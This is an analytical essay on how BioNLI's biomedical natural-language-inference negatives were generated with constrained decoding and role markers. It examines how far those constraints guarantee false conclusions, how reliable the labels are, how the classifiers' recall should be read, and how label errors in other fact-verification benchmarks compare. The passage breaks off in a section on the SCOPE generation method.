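Constraints give more control over the mistakes, but only if they can express the difference between a true conclusion and a false one. Lu and colleagues' clauses can't do this if they only require names, because the supported sentence "Compound K lowered the activity of enzyme M" contains both names. In *NEUROSTRUCTURAL DECODING*, Bastan, Surdeanu and Balasubramanian illustrate the same problem with the sentence "John introduced Kayla to Sarah". A program that requires the three names and the verb can just as easily produce "Kayla introduced Sarah to John".

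Role markers solve part of the problem. The model writes the markers as part of its text, so a name together with its marker is a string like any other, and the program can require it:

D("{regulator: enzyme M}", y) ∧ D("{regulated: compound K}", y)

The supported sentence fails this test if its markers are in the right places. NeuroLogic can't check a relation such as "Enzyme M regulates compound K", but the markers turn the relation into two strings that it can check.

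However, the search doesn't check whether the words around "{regulator: enzyme M}" describe M as regulating anything, so the marker's meaning depends on how the model has learned to use it. NeuroStructural Decoding, a later method by the same three researchers, parses each unfinished sentence and can require "John" to be the subject of "introduced". But a constraint on subject and object would still allow both "Enzyme M did not lower compound K" and the false version without "not", because M is the subject and K is the object in both.

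### The three sets of constraints

Call the original regulator A and the original regulated entity B, and let R be a random entity from the evidence. BioNLI then uses these constraints:

| Set | Condition on the output y |
|---|---|
| Swapped roles | D("{regulator: B}", y) ∧ D("{regulated: A}", y) |
| Random entity | D("{regulator: R}", y) ∧ D("{regulated: B}", y), or the same with R in place of B instead of A |
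| Ban | ¬D("{regulator: A}", y) ∧ ¬D("{regulated: B}", y) |

Swapping roles is similar to swapping names, except that the model writes a new sentence around the two entities instead of keeping the old one. NeuroLogic's requirements are soft, meaning an output can fail to meet them, so Bastan and colleagues checked each output and kept only those that contained both strings.

The random-entity set goes through the same check and a second filter. BioLinkBERT, an encoder trained on biomedical articles, measures how similar the new sentence is in meaning to the original conclusion, and only sentences that score below 0.9 pass. This can catch cases where the model has restated the original conclusion because R is another name for A. But it may also remove some of the hardest negatives, because a false sentence that differs from the original by a single name could easily score above 0.9.

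The ban, by contrast, lowers the chance that the two entities appear in their original roles but doesn't specify what should appear instead. Bastan and colleagues don't describe a check or a similarity filter for this set.

### An example: how uracil leaves a yeast cell

An abstract in BioNLI reports experiments on what powers the export of uracil, a building block of RNA, from yeast cells. One candidate is the proton gradient, a difference in proton concentration and electric charge across the cell membrane. Another is ATP, the molecule that supplies energy for most processes in a cell.

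| | Evidence | Original conclusion | Generated conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does export need energy? | Yes, it is an active process. | Implied | Yes, it is an active process. |
| ATP | Two chemicals lowered both the ATP content and the uracil gradient. | Export may use ATP directly. | ATP facilitates export. |
| Proton gradient | Changing the conditions that govern it had no detectable effect in cells without ATP. | It probably does not drive export. | It facilitates export. |
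| Markers | None | {regulator: uracil}, {regulated: proton} | {regulator: proton}, {regulated: uracil} |

The generated conclusion makes a good hard negative because it is fluent and on topic, and its claim about an active process is correct. Its claim about the proton gradient is also plausible, since proton conductors, which break down such gradients, slow uracil export. A classifier has to weigh that remark in the abstract against the experiment in which changing the conditions made no difference.

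The evidence does not strictly rule out the generated conclusion, because the cells in that experiment had been thoroughly depleted of ATP and the proton gradient might still help in cells that have some. The scientists who ran the experiment concluded otherwise, but for a classifier given only the evidence, the sentence is unsupported rather than contradicted.

The markers match the swapped-roles set, so it might seem that the swap made the sentence false. But the original markers were the wrong way round. The original conclusion is about whether the proton gradient drives the export of uracil, which makes the proton the possible regulator, and the swap corrected this. The following sentence would have satisfied both constraints:

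{regulated: Uracil} exit is probably not driven by the {regulator: proton} gradient.

This is the original conclusion with better markers. The generated sentence is false because the model dropped the "not", which neither constraint required. The model might have made the same mistake without the constraints.

### What each constraint guarantees

Let S be the set of sentences that satisfy the constraints and T the set of sentences that the evidence supports. The constraints guarantee a negative only if no sentence is in both:

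S ∩ T = ∅

If the two sets overlap, the sentence that the search finds in S may be in T as well.

**Swapped roles.** Negation alone is enough to make the sets overlap. In the running example, enzyme M did not change the level of compound K, according to the source. Adding the markers gives "{regulator: Enzyme M} did not change the level of {regulated: compound K}". This sentence has the swapped roles, and the source supports it.

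The relation may also hold in both directions. If an abstract reports that two proteins activate each other, swapping them produces another true statement. Bastan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the relations in BioNLI are directed but "not necessarily asymmetric".

If the original markers are wrong, swapping them corrects the error. In the abstract about ABA, ABA raises the pH, but the original conclusion marks pH as the regulator and ABA as the regulated entity. With the roles swapped, the model wrote that "the ABA-induced increase in pH(i) precedes the expression of RAB-16 mRNA" (markers omitted). The abstract reports this in almost the same words, but Bastan and colleagues print the sentence as an example of a negative.

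Replacing an entity in the constraints with a random one from the same abstract can produce a true conclusion, because an abstract usually reports several findings and the new entity may well be part of one. The uracil abstract states that glucose speeds up the export of uracil. If glucose replaced the proton in the original constraints, the model could write "{regulator: Uracil} exit is accelerated by {regulated: glucose}". The markers would be as misplaced as in the original conclusion, but both required strings would be present and the sentence would be true. The similarity filter would probably not remove it, because it is about a different finding. An entity from outside the abstract would be less likely to produce a true conclusion, since the evidence can hardly support a claim about a substance that doesn't appear in it, but the false conclusion would be easier to detect for the same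 reason.

Banning two strings doesn't guarantee that the conclusion will be false. The model can comply by leaving out the markers and otherwise repeating the original conclusion word for word, by abbreviating one of the entities, or by reporting another finding from the same abstract. But the ban keeps the model from writing the sentence it would most likely have written, and if the model often gets things wrong anyway, the sentence it writes instead may well be false.

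Despite these gaps, experts accepted 84% of a small sample of constrained negatives as correctly labelled. That is well above the 47% of free outputs that lacked support in the SuMe experiments, so the constraints and filters probably help. The comparison is rough because the models and the experts' instructions differed.

### Why there are so few of them

BioNLI has 790 constrained negatives, compared with 7,064 from the name swap. Part of the difference arises because each abstract in the training set received only one edit or generated sentence, so using one method on an abstract ruled out the others. The development and test sets allow a fairer comparison because they include every negative that could be made from each abstract. In those sets, the name swap worked for all 5,000 abstracts, while constrained decoding produced 243 negatives, so it worked for at most about one in twenty abstracts.

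A name swap needs only the two names, which every original conclusion has. In constrained decoding, the model has to fit two marked strings into a new sentence, which was probably difficult. In the SuMe experiments, one of the two main entities was missing from 35 of the 100 lowest-scoring outputs, even though the roles were not swapped. Swapped markers should be harder still, because they go against what the model learned in training. The beam of 50 was fairly wide, so beam width is unlikely to be the main reason for the low yield.

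The random-entity set may also have lacked suitable entities. The edit that inserts another entity of the same type from the abstract worked for only 35 of the 5,000 abstracts, while the edit that inserts an entity from elsewhere worked for 4,108. If the constraints drew on the same software for finding entities, there was seldom a suitable entity to insert.

Neither explanation fits the ban, which is easy to satisfy. If Bastan and colleagues had applied it to every abstract without further filtering, it should have produced thousands of negatives. They must have used it on only some abstracts or selected its outputs in some other way. They mention that they could choose between requirements and bans as a setting, but they report a single total for all three sets, so we can't tell how many of the 790 negatives come from the ban, the set with the weakest guarantee.

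## How often did classifiers accept the constrained sentences?

In 2022 tests, two small biomedical encoders accepted between 32% and 44% of BioNLI's constrained negatives as supported, but only 3% to 8% of the sentences made by a name swap. Bastan and colleagues concluded that generated negatives are considerably harder to detect than simple swaps. The results support this, but one of the rule-based edits was just as hard to detect, and the test included only 102 constrained sentences.

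### Two encoders and two training sets

PubMedBERT was trained only on biomedical text, and BioLinkBERT extends it with training on articles that link to each other. Bastan and colleagues fine-tuned the top three layers of each encoder on BioNLI, so both were trained on every type of negative before the test. The classifiers chose between two labels, supported and not supported.

Each encoder was fine-tuned once on the full training set and once on a balanced set. The full set has 16,997 sentences. Half of them are supported, and name and position swaps make up nearly half of the negatives. The balanced set has 5,544 sentences, with at most 500 of any rule-based type. The two versions share one test set, according to Stony Brook NLP's *What is BioNLI?*. In the paper, that test set has 2,000 supported sentences and 7,126 negatives. The table gives recall on negatives for classifiers that were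 given both premise and hypothesis.

| Type of negative | Test sentences | PubMedBERT, full | BioLinkBERT, full | PubMedBERT, balanced | BioLinkBERT, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name swap | 2,000 | 96% | 97% | 92% | 96% |
| Position swap | 2,000 | 97% | 98% | 92% | 96% |
| Entity from elsewhere | 1,524 | 98% | 99% | 95% | 97% |
| Verb negation | 810 | 91% | 86% | 84% | 83% |
| Number swap | 314 | 82% | 81% | 78% | 82% |
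| Antonym | 340 | 56% | 59% | 50% | 49% |
| Entity from the abstract | 15 | 50% | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Constrained decoding | 102 | 60% | 56% | 66% | 68% |
| Unconstrained generation | 21 | 57% | 57% | 68% | 68% |

Antonym edits, which change one word by rule, were about as hard for the classifiers trained on the full set as constrained sentences, which a language model wrote from scratch. For the classifiers trained on the balanced set, the antonym edits were harder.

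### The headline figure of 55%

The paper's conclusion gives 55%, "barely better than chance", as the result for negatives made with NeuroLogic Decoding. But the results section reports 55.4% as the best model's average over four difficult types: antonyms, entities from the abstract, constrained decoding and unconstrained generation. BioLinkBERT's scores on the full set reproduce this figure to within rounding:

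(59 + 50 + 56 + 57) ÷ 4 = 55.5

Two of the four types come from simple rules. The same classifier scored 56% on constrained decoding alone, so the mix-up makes little difference there, but the other three scores were 60%, 66% and 68%.

The paper labels its overall score for negatives, 76% for BioLinkBERT on the full set, as an F1 score, but it matches the plain average of the nine recalls. That average gives a type with 15 sentences the same weight as one with 2,000. If every sentence counts equally, the classifier rejected about 93% of the negatives.

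Constrained sentences make up only 1.1% of the test set, so a classifier could get all of them wrong and still have an overall accuracy of almost 99%. *Me-LLaMA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024), *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *HealMed* (2026) all tested much larger models on BioNLI, but they add little here because they don't report separate scores for constrained negatives.

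### Better than chance?

When every sentence in a group is a negative, recall has no fixed chance level. A coin flip would reject 50% of the sentences, but guessing "not supported" more often would reject more. Recall therefore has to be compared with the share of supported sentences that the same classifier rejects. If the two are equal, the classifier can't distinguish the constrained sentences from real conclusions.

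Bastan and colleagues don't report that share, but their other figures allow an estimate. They give an F1 score for supported sentences, which combines precision and recall. If a is the number of supported sentences accepted and b the number of negatives accepted, then with 2,000 supported sentences

F1 = 2a ÷ (a + b + 2,000)

For BioLinkBERT trained on the full set, F1 is 0.77, and the recalls in the table imply that b is about 490. This gives an a of about 1,560, so the classifier accepted 78% of the supported sentences and rejected 22%. The same calculation for all four classifiers gives:

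| Classifier | Constrained negatives rejected | Supported sentences rejected (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT, full | 60% | 23% |
| BioLinkBERT, full | 56% | 22% |
| PubMedBERT, balanced | 66% | 26% |
| BioLinkBERT, balanced | 68% | 31% |

The estimates assume that the F1 scores cover the whole test set. Even if they do not, a classifier with an F1 of 0.77 cannot have rejected more than 37% of the supported sentences. BioLinkBERT therefore distinguished constrained negatives from real conclusions, but not reliably.

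Training on the balanced set raised BioLinkBERT's recall on constrained negatives by 12 points, but it also raised its rejection rate for supported sentences by about 9 points. For PubMedBERT, the increases were 6 points and about 3. Much of the apparent improvement probably comes from the classifiers becoming more likely to reject any sentence.

### How much 102 sentences can show

The usual standard error for a share p measured on n sentences is

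√( p(1 − p) ÷ n ) = √( 0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 102 ) ≈ 0.049

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about ten points, in each direction. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that intervals from this formula tend to be too narrow for small tests and recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval. They also argue that each sub-task of a benchmark needs its own interval, so the full test set's 9,126 sentences don't make the figure for constrained decoding any more certain.

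For BioLinkBERT, the Wilson interval is 46% to 65% on the full set and 58% to 76% on the balanced set. These intervals overlap, and the 12-point difference between the two scores comes to about 12 sentences. The gap between constrained sentences and name swaps is far too large to be due to sampling, but the order of the hard types could easily change in a new sample. Unconstrained generation has only 21 sentences, and its interval of 37% to 76% is too wide to tell whether adding constraints made the generated sentences harder or easier to detect.

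Two of the published recalls don't fit the published counts. A classifier can't reject 50% of 15 sentences, because seven is 47% and eight is 53%. It also can't reject 68% of 21, because 14 is 67% and 15 is 71%. Either the paper contains small errors or Bastan and colleagues scored a somewhat different set of sentences. The second is plausible because Xie and colleagues and Yang, Li and colleagues both list 6,308 original test sentences for BioNLI instead of 9,126. If the scored set had fewer than 102 constrained sentences, the intervals should be wider still.

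### Were the hard types simply rare?

Bastan and colleagues point out that the four hard types were the least frequent, which suggests that the classifiers may have had too few examples of them to learn from. The full training set contains 2,064 name swaps but only 547 constrained negatives.

The training data contained fewer number swaps than antonyms (615 versus 711), yet the classifiers rejected more than 80% of the number swaps and less than 60% of the antonyms.

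The balanced set is a better test of this explanation. Constrained decoding is its most common type of negative, with 586 examples, ahead of position swaps (452) and name swaps (413). The classifiers still rejected only 66% and 68% of the constrained sentences, compared with 92% and 96% of the name swaps. They rejected at least 83% of the verb negations, which had only 159 examples. Rarity therefore can't be the main reason the constrained sentences were hard, although more examples might still have helped.

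The comparison between the two training sets can't show how much constrained negatives would have helped. Their number rose only from 547 to 586, while their share of all negatives rose from 6% to 21% and the training set shrank by two thirds. A cleaner experiment would have kept the full set and added more constrained sentences to it.

### What the premise added

Bastan and colleagues also trained each classifier without the abstracts, as a hypothesis-only baseline. These are the results on the full set, without the two smallest types:

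| Type of negative | PubMedBERT, no premise | Points added by premise | BioLinkBERT, no premise | Points added by premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name swap | 90% | 6 | 91% | 6 |
| Position swap | 92% | 5 | 93% | 5 |
| Entity from elsewhere | 69% | 29 | 64% | 35 |
| Verb negation | 81% | 10 | 82% | 4 |
| Number swap | 64% | 18 | 54% | 27 |
| Antonym | 56% | 0 | 48% | 11 |
| Constrained decoding | 47% | 13 | 53% | 3 |

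The premise helped most with errors a classifier could detect by checking the abstract, such as an entity that doesn't occur there or a swapped number, which usually belongs to another finding. On constrained sentences, the premise added 13 points for PubMedBERT but only 3 for BioLinkBERT, which did almost as well without it. On the balanced set, the premise added 9 points for PubMedBERT and 4 for BioLinkBERT.

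The near-perfect scores on swaps are less impressive because the classifiers could reject at least 90% of them without reading the abstract. Bastan and colleagues attribute this to the role markers, from which a classifier can learn that the marked regulator should be the subject of the sentence and the marked regulated entity its object. That works for position swaps but not for name swaps, which leave the markers in place, so the classifiers must have used other clues there. These may include broken phrases such as "pH-induced" and general knowledge of which substances tend to regulate. The difference between 97% and 56% therefore partly reflects how many clues the swapped sentences contain.

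A language model wrote all the constrained sentences and scientists wrote all the supported ones, so a classifier could learn to recognise the model's style. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers reach high accuracy on sentences written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences also did much better on other models' sentences than on those written by people, which suggests that the models leave similar patterns in their sentences. In BioNLI, hypothesis-only recall on constrained sentences was higher, at 57% and 64%, after training on the balanced set, where these sentences made up a larger share of the negatives. The classifiers may therefore have rejected some constrained sentences because of their style, in which case recall overstates how well the encoders compared them with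 the evidence.

The antonym sentences are stronger evidence that the classifiers failed to use the source. The test has 340 of them, and a scientist wrote everything in each one except the changed word. On the balanced set, including the premise did not improve PubMedBERT's score and raised BioLinkBERT's by one point. The classifiers apparently could not use an abstract to tell whether one substance raised or lowered another.

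### Consistency and errors

Bastan and colleagues also grouped each original conclusion in the development set with all the negatives made from it. They report that the classifiers never judged a whole group correctly, and got at least 70% of the negatives right in only 30% of groups.

These results can't be reconciled with the recalls above. On the test set, BioLinkBERT accepted about 490 negatives after training on the full set, so those errors affect at most 490 of the 2,000 groups. Its F1 of 0.77 also means that it accepted at least 1,250 of the original conclusions, so at least 760 groups, or 38%, must be entirely correct. The development set could be somewhat harder, but Bastan and colleagues used it to choose the best version of each classifier, so a fall from 38% to zero is very unlikely. They may have counted the groups differently than they describe. The zero is not good evidence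 that the classifiers were inconsistent.

Their error analysis covers 50 sentences that BioLinkBERT misjudged:

| Source of difficulty | Share | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Similar entities | 26% | The wrong entity's name resembles or overlaps with the right one. |
| Noun phrases | 20% | A hyphen changes which substance acts on which. |
| Mixed-up mechanisms | 18% | The abstract describes two related experiments, and only one is relevant. |
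| Unrelated information | 16% | Other text separates the two entities. |
| Abbreviations | 10% | An entity appears in full once and then only in short form. |
| Several pieces of information | 10% | The classifier has to combine several statements. |

Similar names were a particular problem when a random entity had replaced one of the original two, whether by a rule or through constrained decoding. They account for 13 of the 50 cases and are the only cause that Bastan and colleagues link to constrained sentences. The researchers don't break the errors down by type of negative, or separate accepted negatives from rejected conclusions. They also treat the labels as correct, although two similar names may sometimes refer to the same substance.

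## Were the classifiers wrong, or were the labels?

Both were sometimes wrong, but most of the errors were probably the classifiers'. BioNLI counts a constrained sentence as a negative because a program put the wrong strings into it. No person labelled these sentences individually, and the evidence may still support some of them. When experts checked 25, they disagreed with the label on 16%. Errors at that rate would explain some, but not most, of the classifiers' low recall. With only 25 sentences checked, though, the true rate could be much higher or lower.

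### The expert check

Bastan and colleagues had biomedical graduate students read 50 generated sentences next to their abstracts and judge whether the evidence allowed each conclusion. The students confirmed the negative label for 21 of 25 constrained sentences (84%) and 22 of 25 unconstrained ones (88%). The difference is one sentence, so it doesn't show whether constraints make labels more or less reliable.

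The paper's section on quality control mentions two experts, but its section on limitations mentions one. A second expert would make it possible to measure how often experts disagree, but the paper reports no figure for agreement. Bastan and colleagues justify the small check by pointing to unnamed earlier work in which experts agreed well about the content of abstracts. For SuMe, the dataset behind BioNLI, they measured good agreement among 21 experts (0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But those experts were rating whether a single sentence explains a mechanism, which is easier than deciding whether a dozen sentences of evidence support a conclusion.

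The paper's introduction and conclusion both give the average of the two results, 86%, as the share of true negatives in a sample of BioNLI's negatives. The sample the experts saw contained only generated sentences, although 96% of the negatives are rule-based edits.

The 95% Wilson interval for 21 out of 25 is 65% to 94%, so the share of wrong labels among the constrained negatives could be anywhere from 6% to 35%.

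### What wrong labels do to recall

Let e be the share of labelled negatives that the evidence actually supports. Let r be the classifier's true recall, the share of real negatives it rejects, and let s be the share of mislabelled sentences it rejects. The recorded recall mixes the two:

recorded recall = (1 − e) · r + e · s

A perfect classifier rejects every real negative (r = 1) and no supported sentence (s = 0). If 16% of the sentences labeled negative were actually supported (e = 0.16), its recorded recall would be 84%, because correctly accepting those sentences would count as errors.

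BioLinkBERT, trained on the full set, had a recorded recall of 56%. Solving for its true recall gives

r = (0.56 − 0.16 · s) ÷ 0.84

The classifier's true recall was 67% if it accepted every mislabelled sentence and 48% if it rejected them all, in which case the wrong labels inflated its measured recall. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of the interval. Its fourth column gives the result if the classifier rejected mislabelled sentences as often as it rejected scientists' own conclusions, an estimated 22% of the time.

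| Share of wrong labels | Score of a perfect classifier | True recall if s = 100% | True recall if s = 22% | True recall if s = 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 94% | 53% | 58% | 60% |
| 16% | 84% | 48% | 62% | 67% |
| 35% | 65% | 32% | 74% | 86% |

The 22% is probably too low. BioLinkBERT was trained on other constrained sentences, presumably with similar label errors, and it may have learned to reject them for their style, whether or not the evidence supported them. If it couldn't tell mislabelled sentences from real negatives at all, s equals r and the true recall is the recorded 56%. If 16% of the labels are wrong, the true recall therefore seems most likely to be between 56% and 62%.

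At the upper end of that range, BioLinkBERT was right to accept about 13 of the 45 constrained sentences counted as errors. Including those 13 in an error analysis would mean trying to explain failures that didn't happen.

The labels of the supported sentences are uncertain too. The SuMe experts judged that 15% of conclusions needed background knowledge, so a strict classifier could reasonably reject those. If BioLinkBERT rejected all of them, it wrongly rejected only about 8% of the rest, instead of 22%. Label errors of this kind make a classifier look worse at telling the two groups apart than it is.

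### The abscisic acid sentence

One of the paper's own examples, the generated sentence about ABA (abscisic acid) and pH discussed above, is mislabeled. It nearly repeats a statement in the abstract. The scientists' original conclusion, which BioNLI labels as supported, also includes the claim that the pH increase comes before the expression of RAB-16 mRNA.

A possible defence is that the markers are part of the claim, and that a sentence with correct wording and wrong markers is still false. This can happen. The following sentence, from the running example, has the swapped roles that the constraints demand:

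{regulated: Compound K} lowered the activity of {regulator: enzyme M}.

The source supports the words, and only the markers are wrong. But the defence fails for the ABA sentence, because its markers are correct. The original conclusion had them reversed, and the label depends only on whether the sentence differs from that conclusion.

The paper isn't entirely clear about which method produced the sentence. The table of examples labels the method "Generation", while the text uses "GEN-SEN", which isn't the exact name of any method in the paper. The swapped markers suggest it was constrained decoding with swapped roles.

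A single example shows that such errors occur, but not how often. Bastan and colleagues chose this one as an illustration rather than drawing it at random, and the experts confirmed most of the sentences they checked. The paper's other printed example of a generated negative, the uracil sentence, is correctly labeled.

Still, the original markers were reversed in both examples, which may point to a wider problem. Such reversals should be rare overall, because the SuMe experts found an error of any kind in the entities or their relation in only 10% of their sample, but they may be much more common among the constrained negatives. The model learned from mostly correct markers, so it should write a usable sentence from swapped markers more easily when the original ones were wrong. Constrained decoding produced a usable sentence for at most one abstract in twenty, and abstracts with reversed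 markers could be overrepresented among them.

Suppose that 10% of abstracts have reversed markers, and that the method succeeds on 20% of these but on only 4% of the others. The share of its output that comes from abstracts with reversed markers would be

(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.04) ≈ 36%

The success rates are invented, and some of these sentences would have correct labels, since the model can still write something false, as it did about uracil. But an expert could test the idea quickly by checking the original markers for the 102 constrained sentences in the test set.

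Sentences in which only the markers are false cause a different problem, because their labels become wrong if someone removes the markers or doesn't explain them. Yang and colleagues used BioNLI in 2026 to test medical language models in many languages, with a prompt for each. In Zulu and Yoruba, they ask how the hypothesis relates to the premise without mentioning markers, and they offer only two answers, agreement and contradiction. Neither fits the uracil sentence, which the evidence neither supports nor rules out.

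### How much of the gap remains

BioLinkBERT rejected 97% of the name swaps and 56% of the constrained sentences, a gap of 41 points. If 16% of the constrained labels are wrong, the gap is still at least 30 points. Even if 35% were wrong and the classifier had accepted every mislabelled sentence, the gap would be 11 points.

The result is less clear for the balanced training set, where BioLinkBERT rejected 68% of the constrained sentences and 96% of the name swaps. If 35% of the labels were wrong, a classifier that rejected every real negative and accepted every mislabelled sentence would score only 65%, so label errors alone could explain the whole gap. But BioLinkBERT would then have to have accepted almost every mislabelled sentence, and it rejected an estimated 31% of the scientists' own conclusions. If it rejected mislabelled sentences at that rate, it rejected 88% of the real negatives,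 and 8 points of the gap would remain. With 16% wrong labels, the same assumption gives 75% and a gap of 21 points.

Bastan and colleagues were right that constrained sentences were harder than swaps, but the size of the difference is much less certain than it appears from the published figures. Also, nobody checked the name swaps. A swap can produce a true statement that is still labeled false, and a classifier that rejects it because it sounds odd is scored as correct.

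### Wrong labels in other benchmarks

An error rate of 16% is not unusual, even where people wrote the labels. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) examined 160 examples from each of four datasets used to test factuality classifiers. Several language models labeled the examples again, and two experts reviewed every case where the models disagreed with the original label. The share of wrong labels was 6% in a dataset of paraphrases, 8% in one for fact verification, 17% in one of summaries and 21% in one of dialogues. In one dialogue example, the original label for the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016" was "inconsistent", although the source calls Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016.

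*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) did something similar with 1,749 examples from 14 fact-verification benchmarks. Four large models judged each example and explained their verdicts. Where a verdict differed from the label, three automated judges checked whether the explanation covered every important part of the claim, fitted the verdict and was sound at each step. People then read the remaining 344 examples, spending about four minutes on each. They decided that 117 had wrong labels (6.7% of the 1,749), 159 were ambiguous (9.1%), and the models were wrong about the other 68.

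Ambiguous examples often depended on missing context or vague wording. A fifth of them required knowledge outside the source, as when a news report mentions "United" and the claim says "Red Devils", a nickname for Manchester United. Biomedical abstracts probably have many similar cases because they use abbreviations and alternative names for the same protein.

Seo and colleagues then corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous examples and scored the models again by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported sentences.

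| Model | Macro F1 before | Rank before | Macro F1 after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

These are old models now, but cleaning the labels reversed the ranking of two of them. With the original labels, the small specialised MiniCheck seemed slightly better than o1, a much larger OpenAI model, but it was four points worse with the cleaned ones. On the ambiguous examples alone, o1 scored 9.4 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 13.5. Seo and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks follow different conventions for unclear cases. The selection method probably also contributed, because an example could enter this group only if a large model had disagreed with its label,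 and other large models would tend to disagree with it too.

The "unsupported" labels were less reliable than the "supported" ones. Cleaning reduced the number of unsupported examples by about a fifth and slightly increased the number of supported ones, so more than half of the 117 corrections must have changed a label from unsupported to supported. One plausible reason is that a single passage is enough to show that a source supports a claim, but a reader has to check the whole source without missing anything to show that it doesn't.

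Summaries labeled as consistent can also contain errors. DeFacto is a set of summaries in which people marked and explained factual errors. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), a language model suggested errors that those people might have missed, and expert annotators reviewed the suggestions. Of 500 summaries that DeFacto labels as consistent, 128 contained an error.

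The two reviews that started from disagreements with language models could not find errors that the models shared with the original annotators, so the true error rates may be higher. Their corrections also moved labels only towards the models' answers, which favours similar models in any later comparison. For this reason, Seo and colleagues did not rank the four models that had flagged examples. Nahum and colleagues did rank theirs, and GPT-4 rose from third place to first after the corrections. DeBERTa-v3, an encoder they had fine-tuned on data with the original labels, fell from second to eighth of nine. It may have learned the original annotators' mistakes, and BioNLI's encoders could have done the same.

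Seo and colleagues warn against applying their 16% rate of wrong or ambiguous labels to the full benchmarks, partly because they had already discarded about 42% of the statements as too vague to verify. The rate also isn't directly comparable with BioNLI's, because BioNLI's experts had no category for ambiguous cases.

### Paying people to check

The experts who judged generated conclusions for SuMe needed about five minutes per sentence. At that rate, two experts could each check all 102 of BioNLI's constrained test sentences in about 17 hours of combined work, or all 790 constrained negatives in about 132 hours. A full review would replace the interval of 6% to 35% with a near-complete count.

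A review wouldn't settle every case, because careful readers disagree about hard examples. In the review by Seo and colleagues, two annotators agreed on only 52.4% of the 344 selected examples in the first round. The two experts in the study by Nahum and colleagues agreed on 75.7% of 222 disputed examples at first and on 93.2% after discussing their differences. Agreement among crowd workers was barely above chance. A sound review therefore needs at least two qualified readers who discuss their disagreements and can set ambiguous sentences aside. Removing those sentences makes the test easier, though, because the ones that divide experts are probably among the hardest for classifiers.

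### Deriving labels from logic

The alternative is to build sentences whose labels follow from their form. Wysocka, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *SylloBio-NLI*, fill logical templates with facts from Reactome, a database of human biological pathways. The simplest template is

∀x (Fx → Gx), Fa ⊢ Ga

In words, every member of F is a member of G, a is a member of F, and therefore a is a member of G. The database supplies a gene for a and two pathways for F and G, one contained in the other. For example, the argument might be that every gene in the "HIV Life Cycle" pathway is in the "HIV Infection" pathway, gene MLLX is in the "HIV Life Cycle" pathway, and therefore MLLX is in the "HIV Infection" pathway.

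One way to make a negative is to put "It is false that" before a valid conclusion. If premises P entail C and don't contradict each other, they can't also entail its negation:

if P ⊨ C and P is consistent, then P ⊭ ¬C

BioNLI has no such guarantee, because swapping two markers does not always negate a claim. Templates can also produce near-misses. One example in the prompts that Wysocka and colleagues used has premises about gene MLLX and a conclusion about gene MLLW, a name that differs by one letter. MLLW does not appear in the premises, so the conclusion certainly does not follow. Similar names were the most common difficulty in BioNLI's error analysis, but there the labels could be wrong.

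Wysocka and colleagues tested eight open models from 2023 and 2024 on 28 templates, with up to 200 valid and 200 invalid arguments per template. Without worked examples, the models' average accuracy ranged from 70% on the simplest template to 23% on one that involves "or". The labels were correct, but these scores were still hard to interpret. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an accuracy of 11%, but it answered in the required format only 14% of the time, and most of those answers were right. BioMistral-7B, the only biomedical model, returned nothing.

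The low scores are weak evidence about newer systems. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), six of 14 models judged the validity of general syllogisms with more than 95% accuracy. Some of these six, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, were near chance when the same answers were scored against whether the conclusion was believable. Even a logically correct label can measure something other than what a user wants to know.

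People can still make mistakes around the formal core. In a second task, the model also has to name exactly the premises the conclusion needs. In one worked example in the prompt, the conclusion just repeats the third premise, but the stated answer also lists the second.

The greater limitation is that this approach covers only a narrow kind of text. Its premises are short statements of pathway membership that a program generates from templates, so their logical form is known in advance. The abstract about uracil reports what happened when scientists changed the conditions around yeast cells, and no database entry determines whether those results support a conclusion about the proton gradient. An ontology could show that a generated claim is true or false in general, but a factuality classifier has to decide whether this particular source supports it. For prose like this, someone still has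 to read the abstract to label the claim.

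## How else can generation be steered towards plausible unsupported text?

Besides using word constraints, researchers have steered models away from the source by mixing in words from a model that isn't given the source, using a retrained model to change a text's meaning while keeping its topic, and adding a classifier's prediction to the search. These methods all produce plausible text, but none guarantees that it is unsupported. Adding the classifier's prediction can even make the labels less accurate, because the easiest way to produce text that the classifier rates as supported is often to produce text that is supported.

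### Mixing in a model without the source

Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, needed unfaithful texts in order to train a model to write more faithful ones. Ideally they would have let the model write freely and picked out its errors, but that takes a reliable factuality classifier. Instead they cause errors on purpose, with two versions of the same language model. One version, fine-tuned on half of the training data, gets the source c. The other is the original model without fine-tuning, and it gets only the words written so far. Before each token, the program tosses a weighted coin to decide which version chooses:

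yₜ ~ (1 − αₜ) · P_source(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, c) + αₜ · P_free(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here αₜ is 1 with probability α and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the source is again the one about compound K and enzyme M, that the text so far is "Compound K lowered the", and that α is 0.5. With invented probabilities, the next word might come out as follows:

| Next word | Model with the source | Model without it | Overall chance |
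|---|---|---|---|
| activity | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| level | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| risk | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| any other word | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

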